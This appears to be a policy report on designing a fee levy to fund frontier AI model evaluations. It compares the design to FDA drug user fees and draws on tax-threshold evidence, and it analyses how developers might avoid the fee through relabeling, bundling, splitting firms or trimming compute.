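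The number of fees a company pays for related products depends on the bundling rules. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, but FDA charges no more than five program fees a year for the products in one application. A company with eight strengths in one application pays about $2.1 million. With four in each of two applications, it would pay for all eight, or $3.3 million. In its guidance, FDA generally asks for a separate application for each different active ingredient, so a company can't put unrelated drugs under one cap. AI models have no equally clear counterpart to an active ingredient.

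### The next renewal

FDA's authority to collect the fees expires on September 30, 2027, unless Congress renews it, as it has every five years since 1992. FDA negotiates the terms with the drug industry, including performance goals such as review deadlines, and Congress decides the final text (Holland & Knight, 2026). FDA published its proposal for fiscal 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and must send recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027 (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026).

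The proposal would lower the base by about $48 million, end the separate adjustment for hiring, limit the use of capacity planning and reduce the maximum reserve. Further cuts could follow from fiscal 2030 if an outside assessment finds that the FDA has become more efficient.

Negotiated fees give the payers influence over their regulator. Drug companies mainly want faster decisions, and they can bargain for them every five years, when the law authorizing their fees comes up for renewal. AI developers could use similar negotiations to press for shorter tests or less intrusive access, and they would have more leverage as the law neared expiry. An evaluation levy would be safer under a permanent law that let developers comment on the rates but not negotiate them.

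AI developers could also avoid a fee on each release by expanding an existing model through updates, much as drug companies can now avoid the full application fee. A company can get a drug approved for a rare disease without paying the fee, then add a common disease through a supplement, which is also free. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a new charge of half the full fee for the first such supplement. Companies probably have bigger reasons to start with a rare disease than saving $4.6 million, but FDA and the industry still agreed that they shouldn't avoid the fee entirely by adding a common disease to an earlier approval.

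Other parts of the proposal use the fee for industrial policy. A company would pay half the application fee if its application included data from an early-stage US trial begun after October 1, 2027. Only US companies could get the small business waiver. Because the FDA sets fees to reach a fixed total, other payers would make up for the discounts. A release fee for AI would probably attract requests for similar discounts, perhaps for models trained in domestic data centers.

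### What counts as a release

A drug application has a date and describes a particular product, but a developer can change an AI model every week without renaming it. The developer can also change what the model does without retraining it, by connecting it to new tools or letting it reason for longer. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators' findings to apply only to the version tested, and they want a reassessment when the developer deploys an updated version or makes transformative changes to the technology around the model. If every reassessment carried a fee, a developer that updates its model every week could owe 52 fees a year.

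The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, comes closest to a legal definition of a release. It would require developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a frontier model that is new or has a "substantial modification". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are allowing a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights and adding a new feature.

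The bill's definition of a substantial change would be hard to base a fee on. It is partly circular, because a change is substantial if it calls for a risk assessment, and the developer's own safety framework largely determines when to do one. The definition also concerns how a model is deployed, so it may not cover a developer that retrains a model and offers it through the same product with the same features. The retrained version might count as a "new" model, but the bill doesn't define "new". Elsewhere, the bill lists "substantial modification" alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as something a developer does to a model in training.

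The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for a substantial modification. Each large developer's framework would also have to explain how it decides whether a change qualifies, so the developer would make the first judgment. Failing to publish a required report could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, enough to discourage it from hiding an obvious new model to save $7.75 million. The penalty would be a much weaker deterrent in a borderline case, where the developer can argue that its reading of the criteria was reasonable.

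A levy would need a more concrete rule. The rule could define a release as the first time a developer makes newly trained weights available for real work, to customers or its own staff. Later changes would be treated as updates until they add up to a large change. Evaluators should compare each update with the last version they fully evaluated. Suppose a gain of 5 points on a standard test makes an update count as a release, and each monthly update adds 2 points. If evaluators compare each version only with the one before it, the model can gain 24 points in a year without another full evaluation. If they compare it with the last fully evaluated version, the third update counts as a release because the total gain has reached 6 points.

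### How a developer could pay less

If developers paid $7.75 million for each new model and nothing for an update, they would have a strong reason to call their next model an update. Relabeling would be the cheapest way to avoid the fee, since they would only have to change the name and the paperwork.

A developer could also combine several models into one release. It might launch a large model, a cheaper one and a coding version on the same day under one name, with software that sends each request to whichever model suits it. If the law counted that as one release, the developer would save $15.5 million, although each model could have different dangerous abilities. One drug application can likewise cover several strengths, but the models may differ much more than two doses of the same drug.

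The largest developers have little reason to delay a release to avoid the fee. Anthropic, with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, brings in $7.75 million about every hour. A small developer with yearly revenue of $20 million might well wait, or decide not to release a model. A delay of a few weeks can also move a fee into the next budget year, so the fund loses no money in the long run but may run short of cash in the meantime.

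A release fee would also miss models that developers keep for internal use. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a fee due at deployment wouldn't apply to a model that only the developer's own researchers used. A large developer wouldn't withhold a profitable product just to save the fee, but it may withhold one for other reasons.

In all these cases, the developer may care less about the fee than about the evaluation. If the same legal definition triggers both the fee and a full evaluation, a developer can relabel a model to avoid the fee, the delay and any embarrassing findings. The law should therefore let evaluators examine any change they consider risky, even if no fee is due.

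### Charging for small changes

A flat fee per release costs a developer more if it improves its model in small steps than in one large jump. Small steps may be safer, because evaluators can reuse most of their earlier tests and have fewer changes to search for the cause if something goes wrong. Some updates only make a model safer, for example by blocking a newly discovered way around its safeguards. A developer that has to pay $2 million for each such fix has a reason to delay fixes and release several together.

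But small steps are safe only if someone tests them. A developer that ships a change every week gives evaluators little time with each version, and several changes that look harmless can be dangerous together. Frequent updates cost more to check, so a developer that makes them should arguably pay extra.

Exempting safety fixes would help, but developers could describe almost any update as one. Congress chose a simpler solution for drugs and dropped the supplement fee. FDA still does a lot of work on changes to approved drugs, but the annual fees pay for it, so a company doesn't pay more for making another change. The drawback is that companies with few changes subsidize those with many.

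### Possible repairs

Workload bands would bring the fee for each change closer to the cost of checking it. The FDA already does this for medical devices, charging less for smaller changes. The table applies the proportions of the FDA's fiscal 2027 rates, as listed by RAPS, to a $2 million AI evaluation.

| Device submission | Fee | Share of full fee | Same share of $2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full application | $636,732 | 100% | $2,000,000 |
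| Panel-track supplement (major change that needs clinical data) | $509,386 | 80% | $1,600,000 |
| 180-day supplement (significant change, such as to design) | $95,510 | 15% | $300,000 |
| Real-time supplement (minor change) | $44,571 | 7% | $140,000 |
| 30-day notice (change in manufacturing) | $10,188 | 1.6% | $32,000 |

The $300,000 happens to match the cost model's figure for an update check. Disputes would arise over which band a change belongs in, since moving it from the second row to the third would save a developer $1.3 million. FDA can settle such disputes using its long record of similar devices. An AI evaluator would have to build its own record, and it should start by logging the hours its staff spend on each kind of change, as FDA's drug reviewers do.

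Setting the bands in advance, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would prevent a single update from leading to a new bill. But the FDA made its fiscal 2026 workload forecasts in the fall of 2024, one to two years before the work arrived, and an AI developer could release 6 to 12 models in that time.

An annual charge per model family would copy the drug program fee. The law could define a family as all the models a developer builds from the same pre-trained weights, which an auditor could check against training records. Renaming models or bundling launches would then not change the charge. However, a developer could keep training one old set of weights with reinforcement learning and pay for a single family while the model's abilities changed enormously. Most distilled models would count as new families, because the developer trains them from different weights, even if they need little extra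 testing.

The annual charge would also need a rule for when it ends. A drug company generally stops paying for a product once FDA lists it as discontinued. An AI developer could reasonably stop paying once it had shut a model down, including internally, but it can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Charging forever would be harsh on developers that publish weights, so the charge might last a fixed number of years after release.

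The next table compares four ways to raise the $93 million. In one year, Developer A releases one new model, while Developer B releases one new model and five small updates. Each has one model family, out of 15 in the industry.

| Way of charging | A pays | B pays | B saves by calling its new model an update | B saves by merging five updates into one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.21m for every new model or update | $2.2m | $13.3m | $0 | $8.9m |
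| $7.75m for each new model only | $7.8m | $7.8m | $7.8m | $0 |
| $2m per new model, $0.3m per update, $4m per family | $6.0m | $7.5m | $1.7m | $1.2m |
| $2m per new model, $4.6m per family | $6.6m | $6.6m | $2.0m | $0 |

The last option looks best. It never charges developers for small updates, and they would gain about a quarter as much from relabeling a model as they would if fees on new models covered everything. The third option follows costs more closely, but it brings a dispute over every update for the sake of $0.3 million.

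The last option also keeps the evaluators' income in line with their costs. If developers release 8 new models instead of the expected 12, the fund collects $8 million less and spends $8 million less. If release fees had to cover everything, the fund would lose $31 million and save only $8 million. It would save even less at first, because evaluators have to keep paying permanent staff between releases. This is a reason to set the release fee somewhat below $2 million and collect more from the annual charge. At $2 million, release fees supply 26 percent of the money, not far from FDA's 20 percent.

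A capability trigger would deal with relabeling more directly. Evaluators would run a standard set of tests on every version, and the fee for a new model would be due whenever the scores had risen enough since the last full evaluation. The test would have to be large. Suppose it has 400 questions, and a model that hasn't changed takes it twice, answering about 70 percent correctly. If the two results are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of

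√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

A trigger set at a gain of 3 points would then charge the developer by mistake about 18 percent of the time. With 4,000 questions, the figure falls to about 0.2 percent. A general test could still miss a sharp rise in one dangerous skill, so the trigger would need separate scores for areas such as biology and hacking. The fee would also give developers a reason to make a model do badly on the tests, though $2 million is little compared with the sales a high score can bring.

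Internal deployment is a good second trigger. The fee would be due when a developer first gave a model to staff beyond the team that built it, or let it act on the company's real systems. The FRONTIER Act would supply some of the evidence of internal deployment, since large developers would normally have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use at least every three months. An evaluator working inside the company could check the deployment date against access logs. A developer would then pay the same fee whether or not it released the model, so it couldn't save money by keeping the model internal.

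### Where the drug comparison fails

FDA charges fees on thousands of products, while an AI levy would cover perhaps 15 model families. When a company discontinues a drug, the program fee for each remaining drug rises by about $150, but if a developer retired a model family under the last option above, the charge for each remaining family would rise by about $330,000. FDA can also predict the next year's applications from a ten-year average. Frontier models in the current sense did not exist ten years ago, and even a three-year average would lag badly behind a changing industry.

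A drug company's $4.6 million application fee covers only FDA's review of the company's own trials, but an AI levy would have to pay for the tests themselves. A model that is hard to test can therefore cost the fund much more than an easy one, while a drug that is hard to test adds mostly to the company's own costs. FDA also gets money from Congress, and an evaluation fund might not.

A company can't sell a new drug until FDA approves it. Calling the drug a change to an existing one wouldn't avoid this, because FDA has to approve major changes too. Companies also benefit from the fees, because they get an earlier decision on whether they can start selling. In the United States, an AI developer doesn't generally need approval to release a model, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't change that. A developer that disagreed with the collector about whether a model was new could release it and argue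 later.

The collector would need some other way to make developers pay on time. The FRONTIER Act and New York's RAISE Act both allow a large developer to operate a frontier model only if its registration and payments are up to date, and a levy could add payment of release fees to that condition. Developers would then have to pay first and dispute the fee afterward. Companies already pay FDA fees this way and have 180 days to request a refund.

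## How do firms respond to flat charges and size thresholds?

When a charge begins at a size threshold, firms just under it tend to stay there. Some grow more slowly, while others misreport their size or split into several companies. Charging only for size above the threshold can remove most of the incentive to stay under it. The largest AI developers are too far above any likely threshold to get back under it, so the problem mostly concerns the few next largest firms. But because so few firms would pay the levy, each one that stays out noticeably raises the others' bills.

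### What a flat charge gets right and wrong

Under a flat charge, every developer above the threshold pays the same amount. If five developers shared the starting case's budget of $93 million, each would owe $18.6 million. The collector only needs to know which developers are above the threshold, which is usually obvious. For example, Anthropic could understate its 2026 revenue by 90 percent and still be far above New York's threshold of $500 million.

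A developer couldn't reduce a flat charge by calling a new model an update or by moving revenue between departments. The charge also wouldn't rise if the developer trained another model or won another customer, so it wouldn't discourage either.

A flat charge matches the cost of evaluation fairly well, because most of the starting budget is fixed and, if evaluators are based at the developers, much of the rest depends on the number of developers. At $1 million per evaluator, a flat charge of $6 million would pay for six evaluators at each developer.

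A flat charge takes a much larger share of revenue from a small developer than from a large one. A charge of $18.6 million is 3.7 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million of sales and about 0.03 percent for one with $65 billion. The smaller developer may also have only one model to test.

A flat charge also depends heavily on the number of payers. If the law fixes the budget and one of five developers drops out, the other four owe $23.25 million each, 25 percent more than before. The increase would be 50 percent if there were three payers to start with, and 1 percent if there were a hundred. If the law fixes the charge instead, the evaluators lose $18.6 million when one of the five drops out.

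If two of the five developers merged and paid a single flat charge, they would save about $14 million a year, and the other three would have to make up the difference. That saving is too small to motivate a merger, but if two developers merged for other reasons, evaluators might still have two labs to visit. A flat charge should therefore apply to each lab that trains frontier models, even if one company owns several.

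### How a notch works

Economists call a threshold a notch if the total charge jumps there. Suppose a developer owes $5 million once its revenue passes $500 million, and it earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. At $510 million, it has made $2 million on the extra sales but owes $5 million, so it would have been better off stopping at $500 million. The extra profit doesn't cover the levy until revenue reaches $525 million.

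The width of this losing range is

losing range = (flat charge + rate × threshold) ÷ (profit per extra dollar − rate)

The rate is the percentage, if any, charged on all of a firm's revenue once it passes the threshold. In the example it is zero, so the losing range is the $5 million flat charge divided by the 20 cents earned on each extra dollar, or $25 million. A developer that earns only 5 cents on each extra dollar would have to reach $600 million in revenue to make as much profit as it did just below the threshold. A levy of 0.1 percent on all revenue, with no flat charge, also creates a notch at $500 million, but the losing range is only about $2.5 million wide.

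If the levy applies only to revenue above the threshold, the amount a firm owes rises gradually as its revenue passes the threshold, rather than jumping. Economists call this change in the rate on extra revenue a kink.

| Developer's revenue | Flat $5m above $500m | 0.1% of all revenue, once above $500m | 0.1% of revenue above $500m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $499m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $501m | $5m | $501,000 | $1,000 |
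| $525m | $5m | $525,000 | $25,000 |
| $1bn | $5m | $1m | $500,000 |
| $5.5bn | $5m | $5.5m | $5m |
| $65bn | $5m | $65m | $64.5m |

Under the last rule, a developer always keeps at least 19.9 of the 20 cents it earns on an extra dollar of revenue. Exempting every developer's first $500 million would also raise the rate only slightly, from 0.0886 percent to 0.0894 percent, if the fund were to collect $93 million from the $105 billion in revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI together expect this year.

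The profit calculation probably exaggerates how much an AI developer would hold back its sales, because investors in these companies pay for growth. Anthropic's expected valuation of at least $1.8 trillion is about 28 times its annualized revenue. Even at a tenth of that multiple, giving up $25 million of sales would cost shareholders $70 million, so a developer selling shares would rather pay the $5 million.

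Compute is easier to trim than revenue. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it by 5 percent, which would save about $3.5 million in computing costs at the earlier price of $70 million per 10^26 FLOP and avoid a $5 million charge that starts at 10^26. The model would be only slightly worse. A notch in compute is therefore likely to make developers shrink their training runs, while a notch in revenue is more likely to change how much revenue they report.

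### Evidence from tax thresholds

The clearest evidence on notches comes from Pakistan's income tax, which taxed a person's whole income at a single rate that rose at each bracket. If the rate rose from 5 to 6 percent at an income of 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income would add about 5,000 rupees in tax. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem 2012) used the records of everyone who filed a personal return from 2006 to 2008 to compare the number of people at each income with an estimate of the number there would have been without the notches.

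Self-employed people clustered sharply below every notch, leaving unusually few just above. Wage earners did the same, but less sharply. This excess of people or firms below a threshold is called bunching.

About 90 percent of wage earners in the losing ranges stayed there, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed, although earning slightly less would have given them more money for less work. Kleven and Waseem calculate that without this inertia, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. People with experience of filing were less likely to stay in a losing range. Frontier developers have tax departments, so few would stay in one by mistake.

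A 2008 reform let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one with kinks instead of notches. Where the reform removed a notch, the bunching disappeared, and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching. This is good evidence for charging only on the amount above the threshold, although it comes from individuals, not companies.

A kink may still deter some firms from crossing the threshold. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, a study of South African tax records, finds that people and firms seem to treat the point where they first owe any tax like a notch. A developer might do the same if owing any levy also meant an audit and new forms.

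The Pakistani studies also help separate real changes from misreporting. For wage earners, Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with wages reported by third parties, which are harder to falsify. They concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real.

Pakistani companies paid the higher of 35 percent of their profit or 0.5 percent of their turnover, so the two taxes were equal when profit was 1.43 percent of turnover. In a chapter of *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* that covers 24,290 yearly company returns, Waseem shows that companies clustered sharply at that profit rate. Newer, smaller companies, which paid a 20 percent profit tax, clustered at 2.5 percent. The cluster at 1.43 percent vanished in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax, and reappeared at 2.86 percent after the turnover tax doubled in 2010.

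The more likely explanation for this clustering is that companies overstated their costs until the turnover tax made that pointless. Real changes in production can't plausibly explain it, because moving from one tax to the other barely changed what a company kept from producing more. To account for the main cluster, a drop of a tenth of a percent in that return would have had to cut output by about 13 percent. The published version of the study, *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015), estimates that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income.

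This is a reason to prefer revenue thresholds to spending thresholds. Companies can classify a cost in many ways, and the federal bill's test of "AI-related" spending would depend on how they do it. AI developers would have a reason to understate their costs, whereas Pakistani companies had a reason to overstate them, but the collector would have the same trouble checking them. Enforcement in Pakistan was weak, so US developers would probably misreport much less.

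Kleven and Waseem found a similar problem with how people label their income. Pakistan taxed people at the much higher self-employed rates if more than half their income came from self-employment, and an unusually large number of people reported a share just below half. An AI levy that depends on whether spending is "AI development" or ordinary software work would similarly tempt developers to label their spending as software work.

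### Staying small and splitting up

Many French labor laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, studied all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They used a model of how firms choose their size to calculate the size distribution without the rules. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

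The wider cost depends on how wages respond. In an earlier version with data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2013) put the loss below 1 percent of GDP if wages could adjust and above 5 percent if they couldn't fall. Workers lost the most and small firms gained. The exact figures call for caution because the range is wide and a firm's reported headcount may differ from its real one. Still, a seemingly minor rule can have large effects if many firms are near the threshold.

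AI has far fewer firms. A levy threshold at $500 million of revenue might affect one or two developers in a given year, so it would cost the economy very little, but it could cost the fund a much larger share of its income.

Firms can also get under a threshold without shrinking. When Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989, it gave small businesses preferential treatment. Onji (2008), in *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds*, finds that large firms quickly and widely began to "masquerade" as small ones by turning parts of their business into separate companies. The evidence is a cluster of companies just below the threshold that appeared after the tax was introduced.

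This splitting accounted for only 3.4 percent of the revenue that Japan lost through its small-business preferences in 1990. Onji also thinks the loss of economic efficiency was not severe, presumably because the businesses carried on much as before under new names. These results are less reassuring for an AI levy, because Japan had so many taxpayers that no single firm's split mattered much. If one of five developers avoided a flat levy by splitting, the levy would lose a fifth of its proceeds.

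The remedy depends on how firms avoid the charge. Audits can catch a developer that misreports its revenue, but they don't help if two related companies each correctly report $450 million. In that case, the law has to combine their revenue. Neither measure helps if a developer trains a smaller model to avoid the charge, and the only solution is to make the charge rise gradually above the threshold.

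### The thresholds in AI law

New York's *Section 1420* (New York State Senate, 2026) and the federal FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives bill text) both start with a model threshold of 10^26 operations and then add a test of the developer's size.

| Category | Revenue | AI development spending | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: large developer | More than $500m | No test | Previous calendar year |
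| FRONTIER Act: large developer | More than $50m | At least $1bn | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developer | More than $5bn | At least $10bn | Previous 36 months |

California and New York both count a developer's affiliates. The two states use the same compute and revenue thresholds, but only New York explicitly exempts universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the federal bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

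Developers that pass these thresholds take on more duties, such as having to hire a licensed evaluator in the top federal tier, and a levy that used the same thresholds would add to that burden. The duties may well cost more than the levy, so having the levy rise gradually above each threshold would remove only part of the notch.

The federal revenue thresholds are three-year totals, so the $50 million threshold averages about $17 million a year and the $5 billion threshold about $1.7 billion. But a developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test. A lab that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would not even be a large developer under the federal bill, nor would it be one in New York. Such a lab might be building one of the most capable models in the world for its own use, so a levy should also cover developers that pass the spending test alone.

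New York's test can lag far behind a fast-growing company's growth, as Ofcom's fees would. In 2025 it would have used Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million, so Anthropic would not have counted as large on its own revenue. The FRONTIER Act would repeat its test on the first day of every month, and Anthropic would have passed the bill's $5 billion revenue threshold by February 1, 2026.

The bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. This fits poorly with its requirement that the Under Secretary set each threshold to include the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. If training became cheap enough for a developer with $500 million of spending to build a dangerous model, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover that developer. Under the same rule for a levy, regulation could reduce the number of payers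 but not increase it.

### Do developers keep models below the compute thresholds?

No one appears to have documented a developer keeping a model below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to avoid regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that companies may have an incentive to do so because the rules for counting compute leave much room for interpretation. The warning is reasonable, but the paper gives no examples of this happening.

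Anthropic's statement that most of its recent models used no more than 10^26 FLOP is weak evidence that it was avoiding the threshold. Anthropic also said that many of the models used considerably less, and a developer avoiding a threshold would have no reason to stop far below it. Lower training costs and a wish to serve customers quickly are simpler explanations. Keeping most models small also wouldn't help much, because a single model above 10^26 FLOP makes its developer a frontier developer.

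Bunching would also be hard to detect with existing data. The Pakistani studies had thousands of tax returns, each with a known reported figure. Only a handful of models are near 10^26 FLOP, and two careful methods of counting their compute typically differ by a factor of 1.4. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, could be estimated at anywhere from about 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. Better evidence may come from the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which more than a hundred models may pass by the end of 2028. The current lack of evidence doesn't rule out that developers are avoiding the thresholds, and no large charge depends on them yet.

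### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in a Carnegie Endowment paper that frontier AI law should apply to large developers, not to particular models. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. Their sample rule would cover any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

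They argue partly that training compute has become a poor guide to risk, and partly that some dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews its safety decisions. Two of its models could also be dangerous together, such as a very capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

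They compare this with finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. US law therefore regulates many banks and insurers as whole firms, with different rules for different sizes. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulating each drug individually makes more sense.

Applying the law to the firm also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on whatever it had trained or changed, and separately on any major decision that might bring a large new risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject applying the law only when a model shows a dangerous ability, because developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities.

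Much of this carries over to a levy. It supports charging developers for the continued presence of evaluators, and it makes the list of payers easier to keep up to date, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such firms in the United States. The word "plans" in their rule would also let a collector bill a well-funded new lab in its first year.

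However, the argument is about which firms the law should cover, and it doesn't show that they should all pay the same. A spending threshold with a flat charge would still create a notch. A firm planning to spend $1.01 billion could avoid the $5 million charge by cutting or relabeling 1 percent of its budget.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could also miss dangerous models from smaller firms. They accept this, and admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies. As a possible intermediate step, they suggest a mixed rule in which one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole developer under the law. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act are close to this, with a size test added. A levy could apply to any developer that either spends heavily or builds a sufficiently capable model.

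### Counting affiliates

The simplest defense against splitting is to add up the revenue and spending of companies under common control. If a developer with $900 million of revenue splits into two companies with $450 million each, New York still counts $900 million.

Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate doesn't cover a parent that owns a subsidiary directly. It covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary", and companies that an intermediary controls. A court would probably reject such an odd result, but a developer could argue for it. New York's definition avoids the problem by including control "directly or indirectly".

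A rule that combines affiliates' revenue doesn't necessarily combine their compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and its sister company continues the training with another 4 × 10^25. The finished model took more than 10^26 FLOP, but neither company used that much itself. Under New York's wording, each could claim that it isn't a frontier developer. The state has a good answer, because it defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. The FRONTIER Act's definitions have no equivalent. A levy should combine affiliates' figures for every threshold, including compute.

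Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with splitting through existing doctrines. Courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's debts (piercing the corporate veil). Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related companies, and labor law can treat several companies as one employer. They argue that with so few developers, a bad-faith attempt to evade the law would be obvious.

A developer that split up to avoid a levy would probably be noticed, but the firms Onji studied split up in large numbers even though the pattern was visible in company statistics. A developer can also have a real business reason for a separate company, which makes bad faith hard to prove. Legal doctrines against such splits usually require a lawsuit, while a collector needs to know who owes what before it sends the bills. The doctrines are better as a backup to a clear rule on affiliates.

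### Joint ventures and licensing deals

Rules on affiliates depend on what counts as control, but neither New York's definitions nor the bill's explain this. If two large companies each own half of a joint venture that trains a frontier model, each can say it doesn't control the venture. New York's definition of a person includes joint ventures, so the venture can be a developer, but it may have too little revenue to count as a large developer.

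The law could presume that a company controls a developer at a lower threshold, such as 25 percent of the votes, unless the company shows that it has no real influence. This would cover the joint venture, but it could also cover a startup with $20 million of revenue because a cloud company owns 30 percent of it. A flat charge of $5 million would take a quarter of that startup's revenue. The group's size should therefore determine whether a developer is covered, and the developer's own size should determine how much it pays, with an exception for revenue that the developer has moved to its affiliates.

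Disclosure rules would give the collector some help in finding a developer's owners. Under New York's law, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it (IRMI), and the federal bill has the same rule. For a publicly traded developer, both measures require only the names of those who own at least 50 percent. A levy law should apply the 5 percent rule to publicly traded developers too.

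Licensing is harder because it needn't involve ownership. Suppose a small lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and licenses it exclusively to a software company for $300 million a year. The software company sells $3 billion of products that depend on the model. The lab is below New York's $500 million threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a firm that only licenses or builds on other companies' models isn't a frontier developer, so the software company doesn't count as one.

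New York might argue that a lab and its licensee were acting in concert, but an ordinary license probably isn't enough to show that. A levy could treat a licensee as the lab's affiliate if the licensee paid for most of the training, or if it had exclusive rights to the model and supplied most of the lab's income. Companies could avoid this rule by adding a second, minor customer, so the collector should consider who bears the cost and risk of training as well as the shares of funding and income.

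### Longer periods, gradual charges and anti-avoidance rules

A developer can sometimes stay below an annual threshold by delaying sales. If it expects $510 million of revenue this year but delays $15 million of sales from December to January, it stays below New York's threshold for a whole year. Under the FRONTIER Act's 36-month total, which the government would recalculate every month, the same delay would keep the developer below the threshold for about one more month.

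A long period also keeps a developer on the list for a while after its sales fall, which would give the fund time to prepare for losing a payer. But a failing company could then owe a flat charge because of sales it made nearly three years earlier. A levy could keep such a company on the list but base the amount on its latest revenue. Averaging over several years would suit growing companies less well, because it would lower the sales figure for the firms whose models are improving fastest.

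Gradual charges deal with the problem more directly. Suppose the flat charge rises evenly from zero at $500 million of revenue to $5 million at $1 billion:

charge = $5 million × (revenue − $500 million) ÷ $500 million

If the charge phased in between $500 million and $1 billion of revenue, a developer with $525 million would owe $250,000 instead of $5 million. Each extra dollar of revenue in that range would add one cent to the levy, so a developer that made 20 cents of profit on the dollar would keep 19. Above $1 billion, the charge would be flat and the collector would not need a precise revenue figure. Phasing in the charge over only $25 million would be just enough to keep a developer with that profit margin from losing money by growing, but the levy would take all the profit from the growth. With the wider range, the fund would lose only part of the charge from the few developers in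 it.

A gradual charge also reduces the benefit of splitting, but doesn't remove it. Two companies with $750 million each would owe $2.5 million each, the same $5 million total as one company with $1.5 billion. But two companies with $450 million each would still owe nothing, while one with $900 million would owe $4 million, so the rules on affiliates are still necessary.

Finally, the law could let the collector ignore any arrangement whose main purpose was to reduce the levy. This would cover schemes no one had foreseen, but it would be hard to predict when the rule applied, and disputes about purpose could be long. The FRONTIER Act's rules on emergency orders offer a more concrete model. Those orders bind a developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. A levy law could make the same parties liable for an unpaid bill, so that a developer couldn't leave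 the debt in an empty company.

Penalties also have to be large enough to deter false reporting. New York can charge $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) for a missing or false disclosure, plus an amount equal to the assessment owed. With a $5 million levy, the daily penalty alone would do little to discourage a developer from claiming to be below the threshold. Detection matters more with so few firms. A collector that checked audited accounts every year would probably catch most false revenue figures, but it would have more trouble with false figures for AI spending, which those accounts don't list separately.

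## How can rates be adjusted so that proceeds match costs?

The collector should start from an approved budget, set the rate expected to raise that amount, and adjust later bills to correct forecast errors. Regulators of securities, telephone companies, nuclear plants and banks do something similar. The arithmetic is easy, but late budgets, a shrinking levy base and weak spending controls have caused trouble. For AI evaluation, quarterly bills and a reserve of about ten weeks' spending would probably work better than a rate that changes once a year.

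### A fixed rate or a fixed budget

If legislators write a rate into law, proceeds rise and fall with the base. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had this problem until 2002. Under the U.S. Code's *Transaction fees* section, exchanges paid it 1/300 of 1 percent of the value of most shares sold, or about $33 per $1 million. Trading grew so much in the 1990s and early 2000s that the fees far exceeded the agency's costs, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Reforming the Section 31 Fee Framework* (2025). Congress then cut the rate and told the SEC to keep adjusting it so that proceeds match the agency's budget.

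If the budget is fixed instead, the rate has to move:

next rate = (planned cost + past shortfall − past surplus + change in reserve) ÷ forecast base

Suppose the evaluators plan to spend $93 million, as in the cost model's starting case, and the collector forecasts $100 billion of attributable revenue, giving a rate of 0.093 percent. If revenue is actually $90 billion, the levy raises $83.7 million. Suppose developers also release twice as many models as expected, which raises spending to $126 million in the cost model. The shortfall is then $42.3 million, of which $9.3 million comes from lower revenue and $33 million from extra work.

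If the evaluators expect to spend $126 million again, the next year's levy has to raise $168.3 million. With a forecast base of $120 billion, the rate is 0.140 percent, about 50 percent higher than the year before. Once developers have repaid the shortfall, the rate falls by a quarter, to 0.105 percent, if costs and revenue stay the same. The rate therefore rises and then falls, although the cost of evaluation rose only once and did not fall.

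### What a reserve changes

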